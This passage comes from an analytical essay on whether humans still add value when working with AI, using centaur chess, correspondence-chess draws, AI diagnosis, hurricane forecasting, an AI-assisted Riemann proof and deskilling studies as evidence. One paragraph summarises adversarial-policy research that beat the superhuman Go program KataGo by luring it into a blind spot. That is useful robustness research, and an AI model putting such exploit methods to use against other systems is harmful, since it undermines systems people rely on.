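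This comes close to the contest Brooks had wanted to bet on, and it is much better evidence of synergy than León. Hydra was presumably stronger than the laptop alone, so if the laptop and its owner together beat Hydra, the owner must have contributed something. The main doubt is how many such games there were, since Kasparov gives no count.

The winners were two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Stephen Zackery, who ran three computers at once. They finished ahead of grandmasters and of entrants with more computing power. Kasparov concluded that a weak human with a machine and a better process was superior to a strong computer alone and, more remarkably, to a strong human with a machine and an inferior process. The conclusion spread well beyond chess. As late as 2018 the writer James Bridle claimed that an average player with an average computer could beat the most sophisticated supercomputer.

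Kasparov inferred from Cramton and Zackery's win that their way of working was better. Nobody measured the quality of their process separately, and luck can strongly affect the result of a single tournament. If eight equally good entries reached a final, one would still win, and its methods would then seem to explain the win.

Zorchamp, an entry from the United Arab Emirates that ran Hydra, won the second tournament in the series. The list of winners names the people behind every other winning entry but only the machine behind this one, so Hydra may have played without human help. If it did, a strong computer alone finished ahead of every centaur in the field. If somebody guided it, a centaur with a supercomputer won. Neither result fits the idea that process matters more than computing power.

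Entries that included people won all six remaining tournaments, up to 2008. Vasik Rajlich, the programmer of the engine Rybka, won two of them. Entries with people thus won seven of the eight tournaments, but whether this shows that the people helped depends on how many engines entered alone. If seven in every eight entries included a person, such entries would win about seven tournaments in eight even if the people did nothing.

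### How a centaur works

An engine looks at the possible moves in a position, the replies to them, the replies to those, and so on, then scores the positions where it stops. Players measure the depth of this search in half-moves, where a half-move is one move by one side. The number of positions grows so fast with depth that the engine has to abandon most lines early. It also cannot consider anything beyond the depth it reaches, which players call its horizon.

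A player can help an engine search further ahead along one line by choosing where the search begins. Suppose an engine can search 30 half-moves deep from any position, and each further half-move doubles the work. The player enters a promising line of 20 half-moves and starts the engine at the end of it, so the search reaches 50 half-moves ahead along that line. Searching that deep from the original position would take about a million times as much work. However, the player may have picked the wrong line, or the opponent may leave it on the next move.

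In Marginal Revolution's *What are humans still good for?* (2013), the economist Tyler Cowen listed choosing lines as the first of four human contributions. A player can also run several engines and look for positions where they disagree. Disagreement is an easily spotted sign that at least one engine may be wrong, so extra computing time is likely to be useful there. The player then has to decide which engine to believe. This was easier when each engine had familiar faults, such as Deep Blue's occasional trouble with blocked pawns.

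A person can also manage the engine's time, telling it to recapture a piece at once when no other move makes sense, to save time for difficult decisions. Before the game, a player can study the "opening book" of stored moves that an opposing engine relies on and prepare a trap based on it.

In *Talking modern correspondence chess*, Nastasio (2018) interviewed Wolff Morrow, then ranked ninth in the United States in correspondence chess. Morrow said he plays out the engine's suggestions, judges the resulting positions and goes back to look for alternatives. He then has the engine examine his own ideas, followed by moves that neither he nor the engine had considered. He sorts his notes by type of move, such as pawn moves or knight moves, so that he doesn't overlook a whole category. He doesn't always play the move the engine scores highest.

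Morrow said he had used the same computer since 2008. In his experience, a player who buys a powerful machine and copies its moves can reach a decent rating but not the top. He had also lapsed into copying the machine's moves when he took on too many games at once.

Much of the work happens before the game. Morrow looked through opponents' old games for openings they trusted but had never had to defend against the best replies. Jon Edwards, an American who became correspondence world champion, gives an example of his own in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (Edwards, 2023). In one opening, a standard book recommended that White castle. Engines of the time agreed, because White ends up a pawn ahead, but the defender can block the position and draw. Edwards found a rook move that led to a different ending, which he won against Carlos Cruzado Duenas.

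His second discovery, which he used against the Russian champion Evgeny Lobanov in 2017, was a bishop move that seems to lose a piece. White's win becomes clear only with a sacrifice four moves later, so an engine that searches briefly will reject the bishop move. A month after the game, the former world champion Viswanathan Anand reached the same position and played a different move.

People can also choose moves to suit the opponent. In 2007 Morrow joined a team of about twenty who played a game against Gert Jan Timmerman, a former correspondence world champion. Members explored different branches with their engines and reported back. They couldn't find a forced win, so they kept choosing the moves that would be hardest for one man to analyse, and eventually he missed the line that would have saved him. An engine's score doesn't help much with this, because it is based on the opponent finding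 the best reply.

### What predicts the result

*Artificial Intelligence and the Changing Sources of Competitive Advantage* (2023) draws on far more games than Kasparov had. In 2017, Krakowski, Luger and Raisch collected the records of every official centaur and engine tournament held by then. They identified 112 participants who belonged to the international chess federation and added their ordinary tournament games since 2000. These players' average rating was slightly above 1,800, close to the federation's worldwide average.

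| | Conventional games | Centaur games | Engine games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games in the main analysis | 4,929 | 905 | 122 |
| Share ending in a draw | 39% | 54% | 77% |
| Average length in half-moves | 80 | 100 | 140 |

In the engine games, the engine chose every move, but a person had selected it, adjusted its settings and prepared its databases.

A chess rating summarises past results, and a player rated 183 points above an opponent should score about 74 per cent of the available points. In conventional games, an extra 183 points raised a player's chance of winning by about 22 percentage points and lowered the chance of losing by about 16. In centaur games, which humans play together with engines, the same advantage had no detectable effect on winning and lowered the chance of losing by only about 2 points. Moves that a strong engine judged conspicuously poor were about a sixth as frequent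 in centaur games as in conventional ones.

The rating of a player's engine did not predict results either. Krakowski and colleagues explain that a better engine gave no lasting advantage, because anyone could download several of the best ones free or for about $60, and developers of rival programs soon copied any new technique.

How well someone had done in earlier games with engines did predict results. A player whose centaur record was one standard deviation better was about 8 percentage points more likely to win the next centaur game. This ability was unrelated to ordinary chess strength. Part of Kasparov's claim therefore looks right: some people consistently get more out of an engine than others, and they need not be the better chess players. Anson Williams, who won one of the freestyle tournaments, was rated only 1600, according to a reader's comment on Nastasio's interview.

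But a consistently better record does not necessarily come from a better process. Krakowski and colleagues controlled for experience and, in a further check, for the engine's rating. They did not control for the computers running the engines, and someone with much faster hardware would also keep winning.

The engine games are the weakest part of the study because there are only 122 of them. In centaur games, the estimate for human ratings is precise enough to rule out an effect close to the size of the one in conventional chess. The estimate for engine games is too imprecise to rule out even an effect that large, although a Bayesian test by Krakowski and colleagues favoured no effect.

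Part of the rise in draws from 54 to 77 per cent may come from stronger engines, because the engine tournaments in these data began in 2014, nine years after the centaur tournaments. The rise is therefore not a reliable measure of the errors that people introduce. The study also could not show whether centaurs or engines would win against each other, because centaurs played only centaurs and engines played only engines.

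### From 2013 to the neural networks

Cowen drew up his list because he suspected that humans would soon stop adding anything to the engines' play. He was reporting a discussion among users of RybkaForum, a website for computer-chess enthusiasts, in which whether humans helped depended on how much time the players had. Around 2008, the best centaurs had been stronger than engines alone in 90-minute games. By 2013 some users thought this was no longer true, though they believed that people still helped in games played at one move a day. In games of a minute or less, people had been useless for years.

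He expected choosing lines, managing time and setting traps in the opening to become harder to exploit as engines improved. His fourth contribution, comparing engines, might last longer, but the player would have to search deeper to find a serious disagreement and would find it harder to tell which engine was right. The post on Marginal Revolution says that all of this needed systematic testing. His expectations do agree with the weighting formula, in which the best weight to give the person falls as the machine's errors shrink.

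In 2017 another website, Infinity Chess, held a freestyle tournament called the Ultimate Challenge. The engine Zor came first, and the best centaur, Thomas A. Anderson of Germany, came third. A single tournament is weak evidence, as it was when Cramton and Zackery won, and Zor may have had better hardware than its rivals. Kasparov maintained that year that the right operator with an engine could still outperform the top supercomputers.

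Morrow was equally confident in 2018, shortly after DeepMind announced AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. He doubted that it would reach the semi-finals of the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), the main contest between engines, and was certain that it would not beat him in a centaur game. He thought that Leela, a public engine built on the same idea, could not catch up with the knowledge in correspondence players' databases. Leela won TCEC in 2019. Stockfish regained the title in 2020, after its developers added their own neural network.

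### Correspondence chess runs out of wins

Correspondence chess gives people the best chance to contribute, because they have days to think about each move. The International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) permits engines, and nobody could stop players from using them at home anyway. World championship finalists have come through years of qualifying rounds, so they are presumably among the best human-engine teams.

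| World final | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 5th (1965–68) | Hans Berliner wins with 12 more wins than losses |
| 32nd (2020–22) | Jon Edwards wins with 2 more wins than losses |
| 33rd (2022–25) | 126 draws and 10 wins, all 10 owing to one player's death |
| 34th (from December 2024) | 54 per cent of games finished by August 2026, all draws |

Edwards admits to considerable luck. One of his wins came from a clerical error rather than a flaw in his opponent's analysis. When he recently checked his best old games with neural-network engines, he found serious mistakes in almost all of them. Players used to win because of such mistakes.

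Ten players shared the world title in the next final, an outcome that *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2025) calls "perhaps paradoxical". One of the 17 finalists, the former champion A. S. Dronov, died after drawing six of his sixteen games, and the ten opponents whose games with him were unfinished each received a win. All 120 games between the surviving players ended in draws, so those ten wins decided the title.

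The federation could find only 15 qualified players willing to take part in the 34th final. Tani (2026) writes in *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* that the finished games ended "unfortunately all in draws!" Even so, entries for the championship's preliminary round rose by 23 per cent in 2026.

The last two finals have produced about 183 draws and no wins, not counting the games decided by Dronov's death. If as many as one game in 60 were decisive, a run of draws that long would happen only about one time in twenty.

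A slight advantage in chess is usually not enough to force a win, so draws can hide small differences in skill and can't show that the people no longer do anything. As a rough model, the balance of mistakes in a game follows a bell curve, and a side wins only if the balance in its favour passes some threshold. Consider a player whose average advantage is a fifth of that threshold. If mistakes are large enough for equal players to draw 39 per cent of their games, this player wins about 34 per cent and loses about 27. If mistakes shrink until equal players draw 99.7 per cent, the same player, with the same average advantage, wins fewer than one game in a hundred.

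The finalists might also all be improving on their engines' play by about the same amount. Their games would then end in draws even if each of them would beat an engine working alone.

### A plan beyond the engine's horizon

Edwards's most interesting evidence that the human player contributes is his game against Sergey Osipov in the 32nd final. He chose an opening that Osipov had previously handled inaccurately and that leads to a fixed pawn structure. When pawns block each other, the pieces behind them can manoeuvre for a long time without permanently changing the position.

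After 27 moves, Edwards had a four-step plan, and each step was to make Black push a pawn on the same side of the board.

1. Threaten a pawn advance there, so that Black moves the a-pawn to a4.
2. Force Black's b-pawn from b6 to b5.
3. Force it on to b4.
4. Force it on to b3.

He would then regroup, mainly by placing both rooks on the g-file, and expected the attack to overwhelm Black.

The first step took two moves. The second took until move 71 and included 74 consecutive half-moves, 37 by each side, without a capture, a pawn move or any other permanent change. An engine searching 50 half-moves deep in such a position would score all its sensible moves about the same, so its search would not single out the ones that belong to the plan.

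The engine has no reason to reject these moves either, so a weaker player can help a far stronger engine by choosing among those it scores as equal. The engine checks that none of them loses to a tactic. Edwards needed an idea of where the pieces should be forty moves later, but he did not need to calculate better than the engine.

Edwards believed he could force the third step as well, but doing so would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, and after 50 such moves a player may claim a draw. He tried another approach, and the game ended in a draw on move 119.

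The game is good evidence that a person could pursue an idea beyond the engines of 2020, but it gives no evidence that the idea was worth half a point. Edwards never got to launch his attack, and he is the one who judged that it would have won. Osipov could use the same kind of engines in defence. An engine playing White might also have drawn by moving its pieces aimlessly.

Edwards thinks that long manoeuvres in fixed structures may be the main hope people have left since neural-network engines arrived.

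### Changing the rules to get results

An ICCF congress had draws on its agenda as early as about 2010, and the federation has since tried several ways to separate players in the standings. Under *ICCF Rules* (ICCF, 2026), in force since January 2026, the unfinished games of a player who dies will usually go to adjudication. This should prevent another title from depending on which opponents had finished their games against that player before the death.

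The same rules let organisers break ties by how well players predict each other. During an agreed stretch of the game, each player must send a conditional move with every actual move. This is in effect a guess at the opponent's reply, and the player gets a point if it is right. If the game is drawn, the better guesser gets a tie-break point, or Black does if both guessed equally well. An opponent who always plays the engine's first choice should be easy to predict, so the rule may give players a reason to choose other moves.

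Chess 960 now also has a world title. This variant shuffles the pieces on the back rank into one of 960 starting positions, which makes most opening preparation useless. It may produce more wins, but it removes one of the main things people contributed.

*Exciting New ICCF & TCEC Collaboration* (Bokar, 2025) announced a more promising experiment outside the federation's normal rules. In this unrated trial, games start from positions that already favour one side, as they do in the engine championship. One of the two players who proposed it, Tansel Turgut, is among the ten champions of the 33rd final. In ICCF's *Unbalanced Openings Test Tournament 1 Section B* (2025), seven players, all rated 2,500 or more, play each other twice. One of them, Harvey Williamson, wrote in the computer-chess forum discussion *ICCF tries to value draws* (Uski, 2025) that it was nice to be in a tournament where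 99 per cent of the games would not be draws.

Players make a difference when one converts an advantage that another fails to convert, or holds a bad position that another loses. More wins would not by themselves show that players matter more, because the side with the better starting position might win no matter who is playing.

The federation's 2026 rules explicitly require all rated events to allow computers. The Rules Committee discussed a separate rated division without engines, but ICCF's *Report of the Rules Director* lists the idea among those that failed to win majority support.

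### Whether people still add anything

Players who believe in the human contribution can point to Morrow, who searches for ideas that his engine did not suggest, and Edwards, who won games with moves that engines of the day had missed. They can also cite the finding that some people do consistently better with engines. Sceptics reply that all these examples involve weaker engines. They argue that if today's best engine already avoids every losing move, a person has nothing left to correct, and any move the engine would never consider is more likely to be a mistake than a discovery. They think a player would do better to put the effort into getting a faster computer.

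The sceptics' argument is convincing for quick games, where people have no time to do anything useful. It is less convincing for correspondence chess, because an engine can be far stronger than any person overall and still miss a forty-move plan. But the believers cannot point to a recent win in a world final. Morrow himself expected in 2018 that within 25 years a cautious player with a good database and the best engine would effectively play perfect chess. The first world final in which nobody won a game through the position on the board began only four years later.

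A match between a centaur and the same engines playing alone, with the same hardware and thinking time, would settle the dispute, but nobody in this record held one. No engine played alone at León. The freestyle tournaments mixed people, programs and computers of very different strength. Krakowski and colleagues compared separate tournaments, and in correspondence finals every player is a centaur.

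The more games are drawn, the longer such a match must be. Suppose that 5 per cent of games have a winner, and that the person's help lets the centaur win four-fifths of those. The match would need about 20 decisive games, and therefore about 400 games in total, for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. If only 1 per cent of games had a winner, it would need about 2,000. Each player in the 33rd final played 16 games, and the final lasted almost three years.

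Unbalanced starting positions could shorten the match considerably. The centaur and the engine would play each position twice, once from each side, and one of them would win the pair only by scoring higher across both games. Volunteers could play many positions at once, although Morrow's experience suggests that a person with too many games starts copying the engine, which would defeat the purpose.

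The side without a person should also have more than a single engine on standard settings. Much of what a centaur does is routine, and a fairly simple program could run several engines, find where their choices differ, search those lines more deeply and decide how long to spend on each move. If the centaur beat a single engine but only matched that program, Kasparov would be right that process matters, but it would no longer take a person to carry out the process.

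## Whether the human contribution lasts as machines improve

Chess has become the usual model for predicting how long people will keep improving the work of machines. The argument is that every kind of work passes through three phases. At first, people do it better than machines. Then machines overtake people, but a person working with a machine still does better than either alone. In the last phase, the machine is so good that a person's help adds nothing or makes the result worse. If this holds in general, Brooks's formula, that a person with a machine beats a machine alone, is no longer true in the last phase.

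The pseudonymous writer Gwern named the phases in an essay on advanced chess, which the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge quotes. Gwern splits the first phase in two, giving four terms.

| Gwern's term | State of the machine | Where the best results come from |
|---|---|---|
| Subhuman | It cannot do the task, or does it badly | People |
| Human | It does better than many or most people | The best people |
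| Superhuman | It does better than the best person | A person using the machine |
| Ultrahuman | No person can improve its results | The machine alone |

Machines became ultrahuman at lifting weights and arithmetic long ago; redoing a calculator's multiplication on paper doesn't improve its answer. In chess, The Algorithmic Bridge dates the superhuman phase from 1997 to 2020 and says humans have contributed nothing since. The chess record doesn't support so firm a claim, because draws between centaurs don't show whether humans contribute a little or nothing.

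The last phase may also arrive in practice without ever arriving exactly. Take the earlier formula for weighting two estimates, and suppose that the person's errors are unrelated to the machine's. The best combination then always beats the machine, and it reduces the variance of the machine's error by the fraction

s_m² / (s_h² + s_m²)

The reduction is 20 per cent if the person's errors have twice the spread of the machine's, and 1 per cent if they have ten times the spread. Premise 4, that the gain lasts, could therefore stay true in principle long after the gain had become too small to justify the person's salary or the delay of consulting them.

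### The centaur phase in software

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, applied the chess argument to programming in a February 2026 interview with Ross Douthat of the New York Times (transcribed in Sozai's *Anthropic’s CEO*). He expected models to do part of a software engineer's work at first, making the engineer more productive. Even when models do everything engineers used to do, he said, engineers "take a step up" and supervise them. He compared this to a time in chess when, by his account, a person checking an engine's moves could beat any human or engine alone. He said that software was already in its centaur phase and that demand for engineers might even rise during it, but that "the period may be very brief".

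He thought software might change faster than other office work because developers are used to new tools and pay attention to AI, not because models are inherently better at code. He expected adoption in a bank or a factory to lag well behind what the models could do.

Amodei's forecast rests mostly on a loose analogy with chess. He put the centaur period in chess at 15 or 20 years, but the good evidence that centaurs beat engines in games lasting a few hours covers only a few years from 2005. He also gave no measurement of what the supervising engineers add. Engineers who catch bugs that the model missed are doing what the human players did in centaur chess, but the job of only setting the goal, by telling the model what to build, could last decades longer. Amodei sees his company's models before the public does, which is a reason to take his forecast seriously, but he also has a financial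 interest in selling them.

His sister Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, sounded much more confident about collaboration in the same month. Ma (2026) reports in *Anthropic cofounder says studying the humanities will be ‘more important than ever’* that Amodei told ABC News the number of jobs AI could do without help from people was "vanishingly small". She also expected people working with AI to have more interesting, challenging and productive jobs.

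The two Amodeis disagree less than it seems. Daniela Amodei was counting whole jobs in the present, and Dario Amodei was predicting what would happen to one of those jobs. A job still needs a person if there is even one essential part that AI can't do. Suppose a job consists of 20 equally long tasks and AI can do 19 of them. The job still needs a person, but one person could now do the remaining task for 20 such jobs. Daniela Amodei's statement could therefore stay true of nearly every occupation even if machines came to do most of the work.

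### Diagnosis

Medicine shows a larger gap between people and machine than the trials with GPT-4 did. On 22 October 2026, Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* announced a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI agents act as a panel of doctors. The system starts with a little information about a simulated patient, asks questions, orders tests and revises its diagnosis as results come in. The researchers tested it on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and on a set of more typical emergency cases.

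EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that the system diagnosed 83 per cent of the difficult cases. Physicians diagnosed 36 per cent with textbooks and online references, and 22 per cent without them. On the emergency cases, the system scored 80 per cent and physicians scored 47 per cent. Fox News' *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026) notes that the doctors were generalists, not specialists working together on hard cases.

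*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), the first version of the study, reported 80 per cent accuracy for the system and 20 per cent for generalists. The Stack pointed out in *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* that those doctors worked without search engines, textbooks or colleagues, which few doctors do. The 2026 version improved on this by giving physicians access to references, but that closed less than a quarter of the gap.

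None of the reported scores is for doctors working with MAI-DxO. The results therefore support replacement over an unaided generalist, at least on simulated cases, but provide no direct evidence on premise 4. The next study, on real patients, may not provide any either. International Business Times' *A New Microsoft AI Diagnosed 83% Of Complex Medical Cases* (2026) reports that Microsoft is preparing to test the system "alongside clinicians" at a Boston hospital. According to EconoTimes, however, researchers will compare the system's assessments with physicians' independent evaluations, so the doctors and the system will still work separately.

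The scores allow a rough estimate of what a doctor could add by choosing between their own answer and the system's. If the physicians' mistakes were unrelated to the system's, then in every hundred difficult cases they would know the answer to about 6 of the 17 that the system missed, and would be wrong about 53 of the 83 it got right. A doctor who always knew which answer to believe would raise the score from 83 to 89. To improve on the system at all, a doctor would have to overrule it in more of those 6 cases than of the 53. The estimate is probably generous, because cases the system misses are likely to be hard for a generalist too.

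A second study in Science, from Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, gives a better idea of how fast a human-machine combination can fall behind. epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026) reports its main finding, that OpenAI's model o1 outperformed physicians on a range of reasoning tasks, including real cases from an emergency department. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) gives an example of how such a model could help. A patient with a blood clot in the lungs gets worse, and the doctors suspect that the medication has failed. The AI finds a history of lupus in the patient's records and suggests that heart inflammation is the cause.

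*Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician*, an early version of that study released by Peter Brodeur and colleagues in 2024, also reused treatment cases from Goh's work. Physicians with GPT-4 had scored a median of 41 per cent on these cases, and a preview version of o1 scored 86 per cent alone. A hospital that had carefully trained its doctors to work with GPT-4 would therefore have had teams that scored about half as high on these cases as the next model did by itself. The comparison did not include doctors working with the new model, who might have scored higher still.

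epocrates advises doctors to treat such models as aids until researchers have tested them on patients as they arrive. This is sensible caution about an untested machine. It is a different claim from saying that the doctor will make the machine's answers better.

### Hurricane paths

Weather forecasting is a fairer test, because forecasters have worked with the machines for years. Forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center consult many computer models before writing an official forecast, so each official forecast combines human and machine work. Since June 2025 those models have included AI models. The centre ranks one of these, from Google DeepMind, among its best tools, according to AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026).

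In *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, the hurricane specialist Michael Lowry (2026) compared an AI model's forecasts with the official ones for the 2026 season up to 6 September. The model predicted storms' paths better, by up to 30 per cent for forecasts five days ahead, and their strength about as well. The experienced professionals who made the official forecasts did worse on paths even though they could see this and other models' output.

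The forecasters could have done worse than the best model without making any foolish decisions. When several models are about equally good, it makes sense to choose a forecast between them, but once one becomes clearly better, doing so moves the forecast towards the weaker models. Suppose the best model's errors have a spread of 70 miles, those of the rest of the guidance have a spread of 130 miles, and the two sets of errors correlate at 0.5. Averaging the forecasts equally gives a spread of about 88 miles. The best weight for the rest of the guidance would be only about 3 per cent, but nobody could have known that before the model had built up a record.

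Forecasters also give up some accuracy by trying not to shift a predicted path back and forth every six hours, because emergency managers act on each forecast. Lowry's comparison covers only part of a season, and the 30 per cent figure is for the longest range. Still, it is the clearest case from 2026 of a machine overtaking a working human-machine combination. The official forecast may catch up with the model if forecasters learn to rely on it more, but synergy would require the official forecast to be more accurate than the model.

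### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, was one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) gives Alpöge's account, in which he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

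This was human augmentation on a large scale, since mathematicians had tried and failed for 167 years. It was also synergy if Claude would have done worse without Alpöge, but one success can't show that. His account suggests that the balance between the partners changed during the project. If so, whether people still contribute to mathematics has to be asked separately for each stage of the work. A mathematician may still have been needed to choose an approach, even once one was no longer needed to carry it out.

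People did not have to check the proof in the usual way. Alpöge released it as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step, and Lean's community certified it the next day. Someone reading one line a second for eight hours a day would need about 590 days to finish it. The same reader could finish a 76,000-line version, posted on 25 November, in less than three days, though reading at that speed does not mean understanding the proof. People still had to make sure that the theorem proved in Lean was the one Riemann had stated. After that, the work left for mathematicians was to find out why the proof works and what else follows from it.

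### What chess leaves out

Defenders of lasting collaboration reply that chess is a poor guide because its rules are fixed and both players see the whole board. The Algorithmic Bridge concedes the difference but points to AI's later successes in poker and StarCraft, where some information is hidden from each player. It argues that AI wins wherever someone can state the final goal in terms a computer can use.

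A better dividing line is whether the work has a fixed target at the start. The three cases from 2026 all did: a diagnosis already on file, the later position of a storm, and a theorem stated in advance. This is the most important way they resemble chess, so the three-phase argument should hold well for them. Such cases are also the easiest to score. Much other work begins without an agreed target, as with the house designer who learns from the third sketch what they want. A machine can't outperform a human-machine combination at meeting a goal that nobody has worked out yet. The evidence that machines are surpassing people therefore comes disproportionately from work that suits machines, and there is little evidence either way about other work.

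Even with a fixed goal, a machine that beats everyone on average can have faults that a person could notice. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to look for weaknesses in KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any human. Their program won more than 97 per cent of its games, mainly by luring KataGo into losing a large ring of stones that it wrongly treated as safe. Amateurs could beat the attacking program, and a fairly good amateur watching KataGo's games against it could have pointed out the danger. But KataGo had played for years without anyone suspecting the flaw, and a program found it rather than a person. People may well be able to correct a strong machine's rare mistakes but not know that there are any to look for.

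In the same interview, Dario Amodei gave another reason why other work may differ from chess, which he described as "diminishing returns to intelligence". In chess or Go, extra intelligence keeps helping up to a very high level. In biology, somebody has to run the experiment and get the medicine through the regulator, however clever the idea. This limits the advantage of a better machine, so a somewhat weaker combination of human and machine may do nearly as well, but it doesn't give people any particular advantage at running experiments.

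### Work that moves to later stages

People may still have plenty to do if AI only moves the hard part of the work to another stage. Codreanu and colleagues surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain for *AI in Science* (2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. The scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41 per cent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25 per cent said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as AI makes some stages of research easier, the bottleneck moves to later ones such as testing and checking.

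The scientists estimated the hours saved themselves, and these estimates may be wrong, since the programmers in METR's 2025 trial believed that AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. The answers about backlogs are more believable because scientists can see a backlog directly, although they may also have had more ideas for other reasons. Taken at face value, these answers show that demand for human work rose at one stage because machines had become good at another.

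But people aren't necessarily the best at a stage just because it is the slowest. Scientists test hypotheses because few laboratories can yet run without them, and the backlog is a reason to build ones that can. Proof-checking was once a bottleneck in mathematics too, and Lean now does in a day what might have taken referees years. This reply to the three-phase argument therefore holds only while automating one stage leaves another that cannot yet be automated.

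Setting goals looks like the stage most likely to remain human, since people's authority to choose does not depend on skill. But it can be a very small stage, and a person who tells a machine to "prove the Riemann hypothesis" may have no further part in the work. The person stays involved only if the goals change as the work goes on, or if meeting them depends on details that only that person can judge.

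### The cost of waiting for a person

Keeping a person involved takes time, and that time becomes a larger share of the total as the machine gets faster. Suppose a machine does a piece of work in an hour and a person then checks it in 15 minutes, for a total of 75 minutes. If the machine becomes ten times as fast, the total falls to 21 minutes, and if it becomes a hundred times as fast, to just under 16. As long as the check takes 15 minutes, the pair can never work more than five times as fast as they did at first, while a competitor who drops the check gets the full hundredfold increase.

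Better machines are usually faster and make fewer mistakes, so a human check catches fewer errors and delays more work. A human-machine combination can then be more accurate than the machine alone but still lose to it in practice because it is slower. Chess players first met this problem in their fastest games.

The time a person takes matters less when the rest of the work is slow. A hurricane forecaster has hours between official forecasts, and a doctor who spends ten minutes on a diagnosis adds little delay if the blood test takes a day. Waiting for a person slows the work most when each round depends on the output of the last, as when an agent writes code, runs it and revises it hundreds of times. A manager can reduce the delay by having people check a sample, or by letting the agent continue while they read, though it may then build on a mistake. Both measures keep a person involved,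 but the person and the machine no longer both look at every case.

### When people lose skill

So far the person's ability has stayed the same while the machine improved, but the machine may also cause that ability to decline. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of a doctor's skill is the detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

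Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues studied four centres in Poland that began using AI at the end of 2021 (*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, 2025). The AI marks possible growths on the screen during the examination. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. After the AI was introduced, the date of an examination determined whether the doctor used it. The researchers could therefore compare the same doctors' examinations without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

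| Examinations | Number | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before the AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, without AI | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, with AI | 734 | 25.3% |

Without AI, the detection rate fell by 6 percentage points (95 per cent interval 1.6 to 10.5), which means doctors found a growth in about 60 fewer patients per thousand. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex and other differences.

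The study has no control group of centres that never adopted AI, so anything else that changed that winter could have caused the fall. Venet Osmani, a professor at Queen Mary University of London, pointed out that the number of examinations nearly doubled, from 795 to 1,382, and that tired doctors may have missed more. The doctors also did almost half of the later examinations without AI, so it would be odd for people with such long experience to lose the skill within three months. A change of habit is more plausible. Doctors used to waiting for a box on the screen may search less carefully on days when no box appears, and that could reverse as quickly as it began.

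In the last row of the table, doctors with AI did no better than the same group had done before AI was introduced, although other trials have generally found that this kind of AI raises detection. The 3-point difference could be chance. If AI did help the doctors when they used it, either they had got worse or the patients and conditions had changed, and we can't tell which from this study design.

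Later work has used random assignment, but to study how people learn a skill rather than whether they keep one. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin randomly assigned 52 programmers to learn an unfamiliar software library with or without an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, those who had used AI scored 50 per cent and the others scored 67 per cent. The assistant did not make them significantly faster either. Participants who asked it to explain things tended to learn more than those who had it write the code. Weaker learning matters for collaboration because people who never acquire a skill can't use it to correct a machine.

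In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Stephen Casner and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a simulator with some of the automation switched off. The pilots still handled the aircraft mostly well, but they had more trouble with the thinking that the automation normally did for them, such as tracking their position without a map display. If this is typical, people who supervise machines may lose the ability to notice that something is wrong before they lose the ability to do the task by hand.

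Such losses could end the benefit of combining person and machine even if machines stopped improving. In the earlier example of 100 yes-or-no cases, the machine was wrong in 10 and the person was right in 6 of those, so always choosing the correct answer when they disagreed would have scored 96. If the person loses enough skill to be right in only 3 of the 10, the pair can score at most 93, while the machine alone still scores 90. The person may also become worse at recognising those 3 cases.

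## Whether collaboration should and can be chosen over replacement

A worker can keep every skill and still lose the job to a machine that does it slightly worse for much less money. When a person and a machine together no longer outperform the machine alone, or the improvement is worth less than the extra cost, the case for collaboration depends on premise 5, that collaboration has better consequences than replacement and that people can choose it. Defenders of this premise point to the effects on workers and the value of keeping people in control.

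### The Turing Trap

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a test that a machine passes if nobody can tell its answers from a person's. In *The Turing Trap*, Brynjolfsson (2022) argues that the ambition to build machines that imitate people has pushed AI towards replacing workers, when AI could have made them more valuable.

1. A machine that reproduces what people can do is a good substitute for them.
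2. Good substitutes lower the value of people's work, and so weaken their bargaining power in the economy and in politics.
3. People without that power can't secure a share of what the machines produce.
4. Researchers, businesses and governments all have stronger incentives to replace people than the benefit to society justifies.

The third step makes it a trap. A fully automated economy could in principle give everyone a good income, but the recipients would depend on whoever controlled the machines and could do little if the payments stopped. Brynjolfsson compares this with free trade, where economists proposed that the winners compensate the losers, but the winners grew more powerful and went back on the bargain.

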